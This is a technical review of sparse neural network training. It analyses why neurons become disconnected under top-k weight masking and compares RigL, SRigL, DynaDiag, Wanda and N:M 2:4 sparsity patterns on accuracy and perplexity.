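Neurons in the last MLP layer are the most likely to have no path to the output, because only the unembedding, the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions, comes after them. The models of Gao and colleagues have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. With a random mask at a density of 1/1000, about 12.9% of the residual stream's channels would have no connection to the unembedding. A neuron with one outgoing weight would therefore have a 12.9% chance of writing only to unconnected channels. With two weights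 the chance is 1.7%, and with four it is about 1 in 3,600, so a floor of four makes a path to the output very likely but doesn't guarantee it. In earlier layers the risk is close to zero, because each later layer adds more connections from the channels.

Even a neuron that writes only to ignored channels can have a slight effect, because these models divide the whole residual stream by its root mean square before each read. A larger value in one channel therefore shrinks the values read from all the others.

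### Which gradients reach an empty neuron

Whether a disconnected neuron can recover depends first on whether its missing weights receive gradients. The derivation below applies standard calculus to the procedure Gao and colleagues published. They don't report measuring the quantities it derives.

An MLP layer computes

z = W_in x + b, h = GELU(z), y = W_out h,

where x is what the layer reads from the residual stream, y is what it writes back, and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Let g_k be the gradient of the loss with respect to output channel k. For neuron i, define

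s_i = Σ_k g_k W_out[k, i],

which measures how the loss responds to the neuron's output. The gradients are then:

- for the outgoing weight to channel k: g_k h_i
- for the incoming weight from channel j: s_i GELU′(z_i) x_j
- for the bias: s_i GELU′(z_i).

The gradient of an outgoing weight contains the neuron's output, which depends on the neuron's incoming weights, and the gradient of an incoming weight contains s_i, which depends on the neuron's outgoing weights. GELU has a value of 0 and a slope of ½ at zero, which gives three cases for a neuron with zero bias.

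| State of the neuron | Gradient on outgoing weights | Gradient on incoming weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides empty | 0 | 0 |
| Only the outgoing side empty | g_k h_i | 0 |
| Only the incoming side empty | 0 | ½ s_i x_j |

If a neuron has no incoming or outgoing connections, all its gradients, including the bias gradient, are exactly zero on every input. AdamW may still move the weights because it keeps a running average of past gradients (momentum). With the settings of Gao and colleagues, this average shrinks by 10% per step and is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. If no connection has returned by then, more training can't help. A nonzero bias would change this, since the neuron would output a constant and its outgoing weights would receive gradients. But Gao and colleagues make the biases sparse too, so the bias can realistically be zero.

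If only one side is empty, that side receives gradients and the neuron can in principle recover. This requires computing gradients for weights that are currently zero, as Gao and colleagues do. Code that stores and updates only the nonzero weights would compute no gradients for the empty side. The activation function also matters because software usually treats the slope of ReLU at exactly zero as zero, so a ReLU neuron with no inputs and no bias would be stuck, while a GELU neuron would not.

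In the models of Gao and colleagues, an activation rule called AbsTopK creates another obstacle to recovery. At each node location, it passes on only the quarter of values with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero, which also blocks their gradients. A neuron with no inputs and no bias outputs exactly zero, so it can be in that quarter only if fewer than a quarter of the neurons have nonzero outputs. With a random mask at a density of 1/1000, about 40% of neurons would receive a nonzero input at any given token, which is enough to exclude it. The neuron's input weights therefore never receive the gradient ½ s_i x_j, and it can't recover any more than a neuron with neither inputs nor outputs can.

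A neuron without outgoing weights has a better chance of recovering at first. Its activation can still be among the largest quarter on some tokens, and on those tokens its missing outgoing weights receive gradients. But its incoming weights receive none, and AdamW shrinks all weights slightly at every step. At an assumed learning rate of 0.01 and the weight decay of 0.1 that Gao and colleagues use, the incoming weights would halve about every 690 steps. The activation shrinks with them until AbsTopK stops passing it, after which the outgoing weights receive no gradients either and the neuron can no longer recover.

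### The single-update barrier

A missing weight can receive a gradient and still fail to return. Training applies top-k masking after every AdamW update, so the weight starts each step from zero and has to become one of the largest in the matrix in a single update. If it falls short, masking sets it back to zero. This too follows from the published procedure, and Gao and colleagues don't measure how often it keeps a weight out.

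Let η be the learning rate, and let τ be the cutoff, the smallest magnitude that survives masking. A missing weight returns only if

η |m| / (√v + 0.1) > τ,

where m is AdamW's running average of the weight's gradients, v is its running average of their squares, and 0.1 is the constant that Gao and colleagues add to the divisor. Masking resets the weight but not m or v. The accumulated momentum is the only thing a losing weight carries from one step to the next.

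Momentum can help only up to a point. Gao and colleagues set the decay rates of the two averages to β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. Apart from the first steps of training, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits |m|/√v to

(1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)) ≈ 1.17.

One update can move a weight by at most about 1.17η, however large or persistent the gradient. If the cutoff is higher than that, no missing weight in the matrix can return.

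Suppose that the learning rate is 0.01, the cutoff is 0.05 and a missing weight has a steady gradient of 0.01. Once the averages have settled, each update moves the weight by 0.01 × 0.01/0.11, or about 0.0009. Momentum makes this about nine times as large as the first update. If these updates accumulated, the weight would pass the cutoff in fewer than 60 steps, but it never does because it is reset at every step.

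However, the cutoff changes during training because it equals the magnitude of the smallest surviving weight, so a missing weight can return when a surviving weight shrinks far enough. In a matrix with millions of missing weights, those with the largest updates will take the freed places, and these are unlikely to belong to a neuron that has become inactive. The barrier to returning also changes during training. Gao and colleagues multiply the learning rate by a factor of 1/√L0, which grows about 32-fold as the number of nonzero weights falls 1,000-fold. Larger updates make it easier for missing weights to return. As the learning rate decays towards the end of training, updates shrink and the mask tends to freeze. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores different masks inefficiently, which is consistent with such a barrier but doesn't establish that it is the cause.

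A different way of keeping zeros avoids the barrier altogether. Lunk, Scott and Bungert (2026), in *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent*, give each weight θ a second, hidden variable v that accumulates its gradients. In the simplest version, the weight follows the rule

θ = δ sign(v) max(|v| − λ, 0),

where λ is a threshold and δ a scale factor. The weight stays at exactly zero while v builds up over many updates, and becomes nonzero once v passes the threshold. To save computation, Lunk and colleagues update only the nonzero weights for most steps, so the hidden variables of the zero weights advance only at periodic full updates. Even so, the method doesn't reset them. It can't rescue a neuron whose gradients are exactly zero, because then nothing accumulates.

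### What a floor does about both obstacles

A floor exempts the j largest weights of each neuron from the cutoff. In the example above, a protected weight would therefore build up over successive steps, like any weight in a dense network. Any other weight of the same neuron must either pass the matrix-wide cutoff or displace a protected weight in one update. A neuron can therefore change its connections easily if its protected weights have shrunk to nearly zero, but it tends to keep the same connections if those weights are large.

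A floor preserves a neuron's gradients only if it covers both incoming and outgoing weights. With only a fan-in floor, a neuron can still lose all its outgoing weights. Its incoming weights then receive no gradient and decay, as described above, so the floor preserves only their positions. With only a fan-out floor, a neuron can lose all its inputs, and AbsTopK then blocks the gradient that would restore them. Gao and colleagues don't say which side their minimum of four covers, so it is unclear whether it prevents both problems.

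Floors on both incoming and outgoing weights guarantee that the weights exist, but not how large they are. The gradient on the incoming weights is proportional to s_i, which scales with the outgoing weights, so if the outgoing weights shrink to a thousandth of their former size, the gradient does too. A neuron that AbsTopK never passes receives no gradient at all, however many weights it has. This is one way dead neurons could persist despite the minimum, as some do in the models of Gao and colleagues.

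### Other ways to restore connections

RigL, introduced in *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019), makes gradient-based replacements every 100 steps in its standard setting. The new weights start at zero, as under top-k masking, but they stay in the mask until the next replacement, so they have 100 updates to grow instead of one.

The gradient criterion also favours useful connections. The gradient of a missing weight is the output of the neuron it would come from multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to the neuron it would enter. In a network without biases, this is nonzero only if the first neuron has a path from the input and the second has a path to the output. Pasande and colleagues select new connections by these two conditions, without using gradients. They compared the approaches on an MLP-Mixer, an image classifier built from MLP layers. At 99.9% sparsity, the correct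 class was among the network's top three predictions for 61.1% of images with gradient-based replacement, 57.5% with their own method and 45.8% with random replacement. At 99.95%, their method did best with 47.7%, followed by gradient-based replacement with 42.3% and random replacement with 32.0%. Gradient-based replacement never reconnects a neuron that has no incoming connections, no outgoing connections and no bias, because the gradients of all its missing weights are zero.

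Random replacement can reconnect a neuron that has lost all its connections. Mocanu and colleagues (2017) introduced one such method, sparse evolutionary training (SET), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*. After each pass through the data, SET removes the weights nearest zero and adds the same number at random. They usually replaced 30% of the weights at a time. If a neuron sat between two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices at a density of 1/1000, each matrix would gain about 1,260 new connections per round. A neuron with no connections on either side would have a 46% chance of gaining at least one on a given side, and a 21% chance of gaining them on both sides in the same round. But most new connections are added where they are of little use. In tests by Evci and colleagues on ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, accuracy was 65.8% with a fixed mask, 69.6% with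 SET and 72.0% with RigL, compared with 76.8% for the dense network.

Reinitialisation gives a dead neuron new weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small language models that let only a fixed number of neurons per layer pass on their outputs. Every 1,000 steps, training randomly reinitialised any neuron that had been active less than 5 times in a million. This kept dead neurons rare in layers up to 16 times as wide as the residual stream, but they still became more common in wider layers when very few neurons could pass on their outputs. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a gentler version for networks that learn by trial and error, which draws new incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero so that the neuron doesn't disturb the network at first. Random outgoing weights gave similar or worse results.

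That recipe relies on the outgoing weights growing from zero, as the gradient formulas allow when the incoming side is full. Under top-k masking, those weights would face the single-update barrier. Masking would also zero the new incoming weights at the next step unless they were larger than the cutoff. A reinitialisation method for weight-sparse transformers would therefore need to protect the new weights for some time, which would give the neuron a temporary floor. Gao and colleagues name better reinitialisation as a promising way to reduce the number of dead neurons but don't propose a method.

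Annealing, the gradual move from dense to sparse matrices, helps prevent neurons from becoming disconnected. In the models of Gao and colleagues, it takes up the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest. Early on, nearly every weight survives masking and can accumulate updates, so a neuron has time to become useful before it has to compete for connections. Once the density has fallen, annealing does not help a neuron that has lost its connections. *Pushing the Limits of Sparsity* (2024) reports that accuracy commonly drops quickly beyond about 98% sparsity. Part of its method is to raise and lower the sparsity in cycles instead of only increasing it, which in principle gives lost connections more than one chance to return.

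Training for longer seems to do little to revive dead neurons, at least in networks that restrict neurons' outputs rather than their weights. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) tested 100 additional passes through the data at the final level of sparsity. The share of dead neurons rose from 34.4% to 34.7% on a dataset of simple shapes and fell from 62.7% to 59.8% on a more complex one.

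Some units may stay empty because they are not useful. When Mocanu and colleagues trained SET models on handwritten digits, input pixels near the edges of the image ended up with few or no connections, while those in the centre gained many. Random replacement kept adding connections to the edge pixels, and training kept removing them. This is better evidence that a unit is useless than finding it empty under top-k masking or RigL. Top-k masking gives a missing weight only one update to become large enough to keep, and RigL, which empties whole neurons above 90% sparsity, adds connections only where it finds a gradient.

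## What equal fan-in costs in accuracy

Engineers want constant fan-in mainly for speed. If every neuron has k nonzero weights, a program can store a layer of n neurons as an n × k table of values and another table for the positions of their inputs. Lasby and colleagues stored a 90% sparse vision transformer layer this way, leaving out its empty neurons, and it ran 3.4 times as fast as the dense layer on a CPU handling one input at a time. Their study of SRigL is also the main test of how equal fan-in affects accuracy. It compares fan-in that varies freely between neurons, strictly equal fan-in, and equal fan-in among only the neurons that training keeps.

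### How SRigL keeps the counts equal

SRigL changes how RigL replaces weights. At each update, it goes through seven steps in every layer:

1. Collect the magnitudes of the existing weights and the gradients of the missing ones.
2. Set K, the number of weights to replace. In the runs on convolutional networks, K starts at 30% of the layer's weights and shrinks to zero as training proceeds.
3. Count each neuron's salient weights, meaning those among the K largest magnitudes or the K largest gradients in the layer.
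4. Remove every neuron whose salient weights number less than a chosen fraction of its fan-in.
5. Divide the layer's budget by the number of remaining neurons to get the new fan-in.
6. Drop the K smallest weights in the layer, whichever neurons they belong to.
7. Refill each remaining neuron to the new fan-in, taking the missing weights with the largest gradients first.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons with a fan-in of 20, or 2,000 weights in all. At a threshold of 30%, a neuron needs six salient weights to stay. If 20 neurons have fewer and are removed, the other 80 share the 2,000 weights and their fan-in rises to 25. A neuron that loses nine weights in step 6 then gains 14 in step 7, while one that loses none gains five. If neuron removal is switched off, every neuron keeps a fan-in of 20.

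### Why the cost looked likely to be small

Before running experiments, Lasby and colleagues calculated how constant fan-in affects the size of the signal in an untrained network. They took layers of n ReLU neurons with an average fan-in of k, and scaled the random weights so that a layer's output vector has, on average, the same squared length as its input vector. In any particular network the ratio of the two varies, and in a deep network these variations compound and can destabilise training. For a mask in which each connection exists independently of the others, the variance of the ratio is

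(5n − 8 + 18n/k) / (n(n + 2)).

Constant fan-in lowers it by

3(n − k) / (kn(n + 2)).

One appendix of the paper gives the last term of the first formula as 18k/n, but summing the terms in the proof gives 18n/k.

A random mask gives some neurons more inputs than others, so equal counts reduce the variance, but only slightly. With 2,048 neurons and a fan-in of two, the variance falls by 11%, from 0.0068 to 0.0061. With a fan-in of 20, it falls by 2.5%. Lasby and colleagues concluded that the constraint should at least not impair training.

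However, the formulas cover only random weights and masks, before training. They also disagree with the experiments on width, where networks that could give up width for more fan-in did better. When the fan-in k is much smaller than the width n, the variance under constant fan-in is approximately (5k + 15)/(nk), where nk is the layer's budget. At a fixed budget, the variance therefore grows with k, which favours many neurons with few inputs each. For example, halving the width from 2,048 to 1,024 and doubling the fan-in from two to four would raise the variance from 0.0061 to 0.0085.

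### Accuracy against RigL

The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The three ResNets are convolutional networks, in which each filter counts as a neuron, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Network and dataset | Sparsity | RigL | SRigL, every neuron kept | SRigL, removal allowed |
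|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 95.1 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| | 95% | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| | 99% | 92.9 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Wide ResNet-22, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| | 95% | 92.1 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| | 99% | 84.9 | 76.9 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80% | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| | 90% | 72.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| | 95% | 69.6 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| | 99% | 51.4 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80% | 77.9 | 73.5 | 77.5 |
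| | 90% | 76.4 | 71.3 | 76.0 |

In the convolutional networks, strictly equal fan-in barely reduced accuracy up to 90% sparsity, but at 99% it reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 8.0 points. The transformer lost 4.4 points at only 80% sparsity and 5.1 at 90%. When SRigL was allowed to remove neurons, its accuracy was within 0.5 points of RigL's in every case except Wide ResNet-22 at 99% sparsity, where it was 2.2 points lower.

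The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of five runs, but each ImageNet figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point on ImageNet mean little. The matrices that compute the transformer's queries, keys and values stayed dense, so its stated sparsities of 80% and 90% fall to about 60% and 68% when those matrices are counted.

The gap reappeared with longer training. With five times as many passes through the data, SRigL with removal reached 76.2% on ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity and 73.6% at 95%, compared with 76.6% and 74.6% for RigL. The RigL figures come from the original RigL paper, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table.

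### The case for letting width shrink

Lasby and colleagues attribute the pattern to what RigL does when unconstrained. In ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity, RigL removed every incoming weight from 10.9% of the neurons. They say this happens above 90% sparsity, but they also found that RigL removed a significant number of neurons from ViT-B/16 at 80%. At 90% sparsity, some of the surviving neurons had up to ten times the average fan-in of their layer.

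These findings support an argument against any guaranteed minimum. When the total number of connections is fixed, giving more to one neuron leaves fewer for the others. A neuron with only one or two inputs can respond to much less than one with 20, which can detect a combination of features. RigL concentrated its weights in fewer neurons. SRigL lost accuracy when it had to keep every neuron and usually regained most of it when it could drop some. Training may therefore work better with fewer, better-connected neurons, in which case a floor gives weights to neurons that the network would be better off without.

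Another method, Chase, provides some evidence that removing channels can improve accuracy. It removes a share of a network's channels that the user sets in advance. With 40% of channels removed, its reported accuracy on ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity was 74.0%, compared with 72.8% for RigL. But Chase also ranks weights across the whole network instead of within each layer, and its figures come from a separate paper, so removing channels may not explain the whole difference.

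At 80% sparsity, ViT-B/16 lost 4.4 points of accuracy even though each neuron in the first layer of its MLP blocks kept about 154 of its 768 inputs, which should be plenty. This doesn't fit the idea that equal fan-in leaves neurons with too few inputs. Lasby and colleagues suggest that the few very densely connected neurons matter for accuracy. Under constant fan-in, neurons can have more connections only if other neurons are removed. Consistent with this, ViT-B/16 did best when neurons were removed unless 90% to 99% of their connections were salient. Lasby and colleagues set this threshold to 95% for the results in the table. For the convolutional networks they set it to 30%, and the results were insensitive to the exact value.

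A low floor is much less restrictive than equal fan-in. A floor of j reserves at most a fraction j/m of the weights, where m is the average fan-in. In the layer with 154 connections per neuron, a floor of four would reserve 2.6% of the weights, and training would have kept most of those anyway. The accuracy ViT-B/16 lost under equal fan-in is therefore a poor estimate of what it would lose under a low floor. But in a matrix with an average fan-in of two, as in the sparsest weight-sparse transformers, even a floor of one reserves half of the weights. The argument for letting width shrink is much stronger in that case, though none of these experiments reached such low densities.

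### Unneeded neurons or accidental losses

Some of the neurons that RigL disconnects could have become useful if they had kept a few connections for longer. A neuron can lose all its weights merely because they are small, and gradient-based growth can't reconnect a neuron that has no bias and has lost all its incoming and outgoing weights.

SRigL's removal step has a similar weakness, because it also ranks a neuron's weights against the rest of the layer and doesn't measure how much removing the neuron raises the loss. In ViT-B/16, it removed relatively fewer neurons at 95% and 99% sparsity than at 80% and 90%. Lasby and colleagues attribute this to the small number of weights per neuron at extreme sparsity, which causes more neurons to count as salient. The number of neurons SRigL removes therefore depends partly on its threshold and doesn't measure how many the network needs.

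They also chose the 95% threshold after comparing the test accuracy of ViT-B/16 at several settings. Choosing a setting by test accuracy tends to inflate the result slightly, but this could hardly account for an improvement of four or five points.

The comparison of SRigL with and without removal therefore supports only the conclusion that when all the remaining neurons must have equal fan-in, a network does better with fewer of them. It doesn't show whether RigL empties the right neurons. Lasby and colleagues don't report two experiments that would help settle this. The first would train a narrower network from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. If it matched RigL, then which neurons were removed would hardly matter. The second would add a low fan-in floor to RigL and leave the counts otherwise free, to measure directly how much the floor reduces accuracy.

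Some evidence from other networks favors keeping more neurons. Pasande and colleagues improved accuracy at 99.9% sparsity by steering connections towards complete paths. Gao and colleagues found that wider transformers did better at the same L0 budget, even though their method guarantees each neuron four nonzero values. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple preference for narrow layers. However, a wider model gives training more candidate neurons to choose from, and the benefit could come from that choice even if many candidates end up dead.

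### Newer comparisons in transformers

The 2023 study included only one transformer and no language models. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (Tyagi, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) compared SRigL with RigL in three sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet and two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. The GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on Wikipedia text. Each table cell gives RigL's result, then SRigL's.

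| Model | Measure | 60% sparsity | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | 79.75 / 77.79 | 78.71 / 77.35 | 77.24 / 75.90 |
| ViT-L/16 | Accuracy | 81.85 / 79.87 | 81.70 / 77.54 | 78.26 / 75.46 |
| ViT-H/14 | Accuracy | 83.84 / 80.62 | 82.85 / 75.42 | 80.52 / 76.58 |
| GPT-2 Small | Perplexity | 23.79 / 25.09 | 29.87 / 31.08 | 53.76 / 62.55 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity | 23.49 / 26.09 | 28.87 / 32.16 | 51.76 / 55.66 |

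SRigL did worse in every case, by more than the earlier study would suggest. At 90% sparsity, the perplexity gap corresponds to a loss increase of 0.15 nats per token for GPT-2 Small and 0.07 for GPT-2 Medium. Even at 40% sparsity, where neurons have plenty of inputs, perplexity was 1.8% higher in the small model and 3.4% higher in the medium one.

Tyagi and colleagues don't say whether they allowed SRigL to remove neurons, but they probably did, because their ViT-B/16 scores at 80% and 90% sparsity are within 0.2 points of those Lasby's group obtained with removal and about four points above those without it. They may not have tuned the removal threshold for each model, and Lasby's group found that vision transformers are sensitive to it. ViT-H/14 scored lower at 80% sparsity than at 90%, which suggests that some runs went badly for reasons unrelated to sparsity. The results for the two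 larger vision transformers come from single runs.

*SHUFFLESPARSE* (Tyagi, Young and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, suggests that part of the gap comes from the training procedure. It adds a learned reordering of the inputs to each sparse layer. Averaged over five levels of sparsity, this reduced the gap between SRigL's perplexity and RigL's from 7.6% to 4.0% on GPT-2 Medium, and from 5.9% to 3.9% on GPT-2 Small. Nearly all the baseline figures match those in the previous paper, so this isn't an independent replication of the gap.

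*SHUFFLESPARSE* attributes the gap to structured patterns allowing too few arrangements of weights. That can't explain why reordering the inputs helps with constant fan-in. This constraint doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so reordering them doesn't let SRigL represent any additional networks. Consistent with this, fixed random reorderings left the average gap on GPT-2 Medium at 7.6%.

A likelier explanation is that the learned reordering starts as a matrix that blends the inputs and only later becomes a strict one-to-one reordering. Until then, a neuron can receive information from many more inputs than its fan-in allows. This may help training find better connections, even though the final network has the same equal fan-in as before.

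DynaDiag, a method from Tyagi and colleagues, is further evidence that equal counts need not reduce accuracy much. It places nonzero weights along diagonals that wrap around the edges of the matrix. In a square matrix, K diagonals give every row and every column exactly K nonzeros, so the pattern guarantees both fan-in and fan-out. A rectangular matrix needs several diagonals to reach every neuron. For example, one diagonal in a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns covers only 768 rows.

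This pattern is stricter than constant fan-in in square layers, but it came closer to RigL's performance than SRigL did. At 90% sparsity, DynaDiag reached 76.91% accuracy on ViT-B/16 and a perplexity of 56.33 on GPT-2 Small. Tyagi and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 and an MLP-Mixer at up to 99.99% sparsity, and report that DynaDiag outperformed RigL at the extreme levels.

Much of this is due to DynaDiag's schedule, which starts with many diagonals and gradually reduces them, whereas RigL and SRigL are sparse from the beginning. When DynaDiag used its final sparsity from the start, its accuracy on ViT-B/16 at 90% fell to 72.74%, below SRigL's 75.90%. The schedule therefore made a bigger difference than the choice between equal and free counts. Gao and colleagues also start dense and gradually remove weights, so their models may lose less accuracy from equal counts than SRigL did.

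### Pruning a language model row by row

Equal counts can even help when the weights are already trained. In 2023, Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B using Wanda, their pruning method, which scores each weight by its magnitude and the size of its input. Perplexity was 7.26 when they ranked the scores within each neuron's row, which keeps the counts equal, and 7.95 when they ranked them across the whole layer. With magnitude alone as the score, the figures were 13.41 and 17.29. They didn't find the same advantage in image classifiers.

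This doesn't contradict the case for letting width shrink, because the conditions are very different. At 50% sparsity, every neuron keeps half of its inputs, so giving each the same number leaves none with too few. The later layers have also learned to use every neuron's output and get no further training to adapt if one disappears, whereas during sparse training the rest of the network can adjust to the loss.

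Tyagi and colleagues provide a less direct comparison at higher sparsity. They applied Wanda to GPT-2 Small and got a perplexity of 53.07 at 90% sparsity, slightly better than RigL's 53.76 and far better than SRigL's 62.55. Wanda's standard form gives every neuron in a layer the same fan-in, so a good network with equal fan-in seems to exist at this sparsity. However, finding it took dense training, which sparse training is meant to avoid, followed by fine-tuning.

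### Output layers with very many labels

The argument for removing neurons is weakest in an output layer, where each neuron represents a particular answer. A hidden neuron can be removed if others compensate for it, but an output neuron that loses all its inputs gives the same score for every example, so the model can no longer distinguish the examples where that answer applies.

This matters in extreme multi-label classification, which assigns each item a few labels out of hundreds of thousands or millions. In *HASTE*, Ullah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers with a fixed fan-in for most labels. Labels with similar meanings form groups of 16, 32 or 64 that share the same inputs, but each label has its own weights. For the 670,091 labels in Amazon-670K, a product recommendation dataset, a dense output layer with 768 inputs would need about 515 million weights.

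The table shows how fan-in affects precision at 1, the percentage of items whose top-ranked label is correct.

| Fan-in per label | Sparsity | Precision at 1 | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 96% | 47.2 | 1.9 GiB |
| 64 | 92% | 48.1 | 2.1 GiB |
| 128 | 83% | 49.4 | 2.3 GiB |
| 256 | 67% | 50.2 | 2.6 GiB |
| 768 (dense) | 0% | 50.6 | 11.9 GiB |

With a third of the connections, the classifier came within 0.4 points of the dense one, so fixed fan-in can work well. The runs varied the number of connections per neuron but never compared equal fan-in with unequal fan-in, so they don't show whether distributing the same number of weights differently would work better.

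Ullah and colleagues report scores for RigL and for SPARTEX, an earlier method that gives each label the same fixed number of inputs. SPARTEX scored 47.1 on Amazon-670K and RigL 45.2. On AmazonTitles-670K, which uses only product titles, the scores were 42.6 and 42.0. SPARTEX's higher scores may be unrelated to its equal fan-in, because it also trains on an additional objective and Ullah and colleagues don't state RigL's sparsity in the comparison.

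Even HASTE gives the most frequent 2% to 5% of labels a dense layer, which raised precision at 1 on Amazon-670K from 46.8 to 48.1 at a fan-in of 64. If those labels connect to all 768 inputs, the average fan-in rises to between 78 and 99, so some of the improvement may come from the extra weights. Ullah and colleagues argue that the dense layer also gives the rest of the network a more consistent training signal, since scores that emphasise rare labels improved over earlier sparse methods too.

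## What N:M patterns cost in loss

Under an exact 2:4 pattern, each neuron keeps half of its inputs, so none can lose them all. Any loss the pattern adds at this density comes from where the weights are placed, not from having too few connections.

### Why hardware favours 2:4

A graphics chip multiplies matrices quickly because it handles many neighbouring numbers in the same way at once. Scattered zeros disrupt this because the chip has to look up where each nonzero weight belongs. A 2:4 pattern makes the lookup easier. For every four weights, the chip stores two values and a two-bit code for the position of each. As *Compression Trinity* explains, the chip uses the codes to select the matching inputs and skips the multiplications by zero. Four 16-bit weights therefore shrink from 64 bits to 36, or 56% of their original size. Huang and colleagues measured 57% to 58% for whole language models.

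The nominal speedup is a factor of two. PyTorch's *accelerating neural network training* reports a practical speedup of up to 1.6 times for matrix multiplication. Other measurements vary with the model and the software. In *ARMOR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one layer of the language model Qwen 2.5 14B ran 1.86 times as fast, but the whole model generated text only 1.07 times as fast. Huang and colleagues, using different software, report gains of 1.4 to 2.1 times for whole LLaMA-2 models and attribute the results above two to lower memory pressure.

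### Pruning without retraining

Liu and colleagues separated the loss added by the pattern from the loss added by sparsity. They pruned the same trained models to several patterns with NoWag-P, a method that does no retraining. It rescales the rows and columns of each matrix, scores every weight by its square times the squared size of its input, and keeps the highest-scoring weights. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles.

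| Pattern | Density | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 5.12 | 4.57 |
| 6:8 | 75% | 5.35 | 4.76 |
| 5:8 | 62.5% | 5.89 | 5.14 |
| Unstructured | 50% | 6.37 | 5.49 |
| 4:8 | 50% | 8.04 | 6.47 |
| 2:4 | 50% | 11.14 | 8.28 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the logarithm of a ratio of perplexities gives the difference in loss. For the 7B model, removing half the weights without a pattern constraint raises the loss by 0.22 nats per token. Requiring a 4:8 pattern adds 0.23 to that increase, while requiring a 2:4 pattern instead adds 0.56. For the 13B model, the three figures are 0.18, 0.16 and 0.41. The pattern therefore accounts for about 70% of the loss increase from 2:4 pruning in these models, and sparsity accounts for the rest.

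The increase in loss from an N:M pattern looks smaller when measured by the extra weights needed to offset it. A 5:8 pattern keeps one more weight in every eight than a 4:8 pattern, and it beats unstructured pruning at 50% sparsity. Offsetting the restriction to groups of eight therefore takes at most 12.5 percentage points of extra density.

Smaller groups do worse because they force the mask to drop more of the large weights. If a neuron's inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, the squared error that pruning causes in its output is proportional to the sum of the squares of the removed weights. For normally distributed weights, pruning the smaller half of the whole matrix removes 7.1% of the total sum of squares, while a 4:8 pattern removes 10.3% and a 2:4 pattern removes 13.2%. Only 37.5% of groups of four contain exactly two weights from the matrix's larger half. In the other groups,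 a 2:4 pattern has to drop a large weight or keep a small one. Overall, a 2:4 mask replaces about 19% of the weights that an unrestricted mask would keep, and a 4:8 mask replaces about 14%.

Equal fan-in adds almost nothing to the loss increase from N:M patterns. Liu and colleagues cite perplexity nearly 59% higher when Wanda pruned LLaMA-7B to 2:4 instead of to 50% unstructured sparsity. Wanda's "unstructured" version already has equal fan-in, so the whole increase comes from dividing each row into groups of four.

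Pruning can do more damage than perplexity shows. Liu and colleagues tested three standard 2:4 methods on Qwen 2.5 7B. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82% to between 28% and 37%, depending on the method. The 72B version fell from 90% to between 72% and 76%.

ARMOR places the 2:4 matrix between two small matrices that mix channels in blocks of 128. In the paper that introduced ARMOR, this added about 5% to the size of the 7B model and lowered its perplexity from 11.14 to 7.21. But the product of the three matrices generally has many more nonzeros than the 2:4 matrix alone, so ARMOR is better suited to speeding up a model than to limiting each neuron's connections.

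### Training a network to fit the pattern

Mishra and colleagues recommend training a dense network, pruning it to 2:4 by magnitude, and training it again with the mask fixed so that the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones. *Extreme Model Compression with Structured Sparsity at Low Precision* (Liu, Dvornik and Liu, 2025) reports that the image classifier ResNet-18 scored 69.76% on ImageNet when dense and 69.96% after pruning to 2:4 and fine-tuning.

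Retraining with a fixed mask can't correct a bad choice of weights. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch*, introduced a method called SR-STE that trains the weights and the mask together. It keeps a full dense matrix W throughout training and computes a new mask M from the magnitudes at every step. The network runs with the masked weights, but the update applies to all of them:

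W ← W − γ [ g(M ⊙ W) + λ (1 − M) ⊙ W ].

Here γ is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights after masking, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The first term in the brackets is the straight-through estimator, which treats the masking step as if it changed nothing, so weights that are currently masked out receive gradients too. The second term shrinks only the masked-out weights, at a rate set by λ, which keeps the mask from changing constantly.

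In SR-STE, a masked weight keeps its value from one step to the next, so it doesn't have to grow large enough to return in a single update, as it does under top-k masking in the models of Gao and colleagues. Under a steady gradient g, the weight moves towards −g/λ and returns to the network once its magnitude exceeds that of the smallest weight kept in its group. If the gradient is too small, the decay prevents the weight from ever reaching that magnitude.

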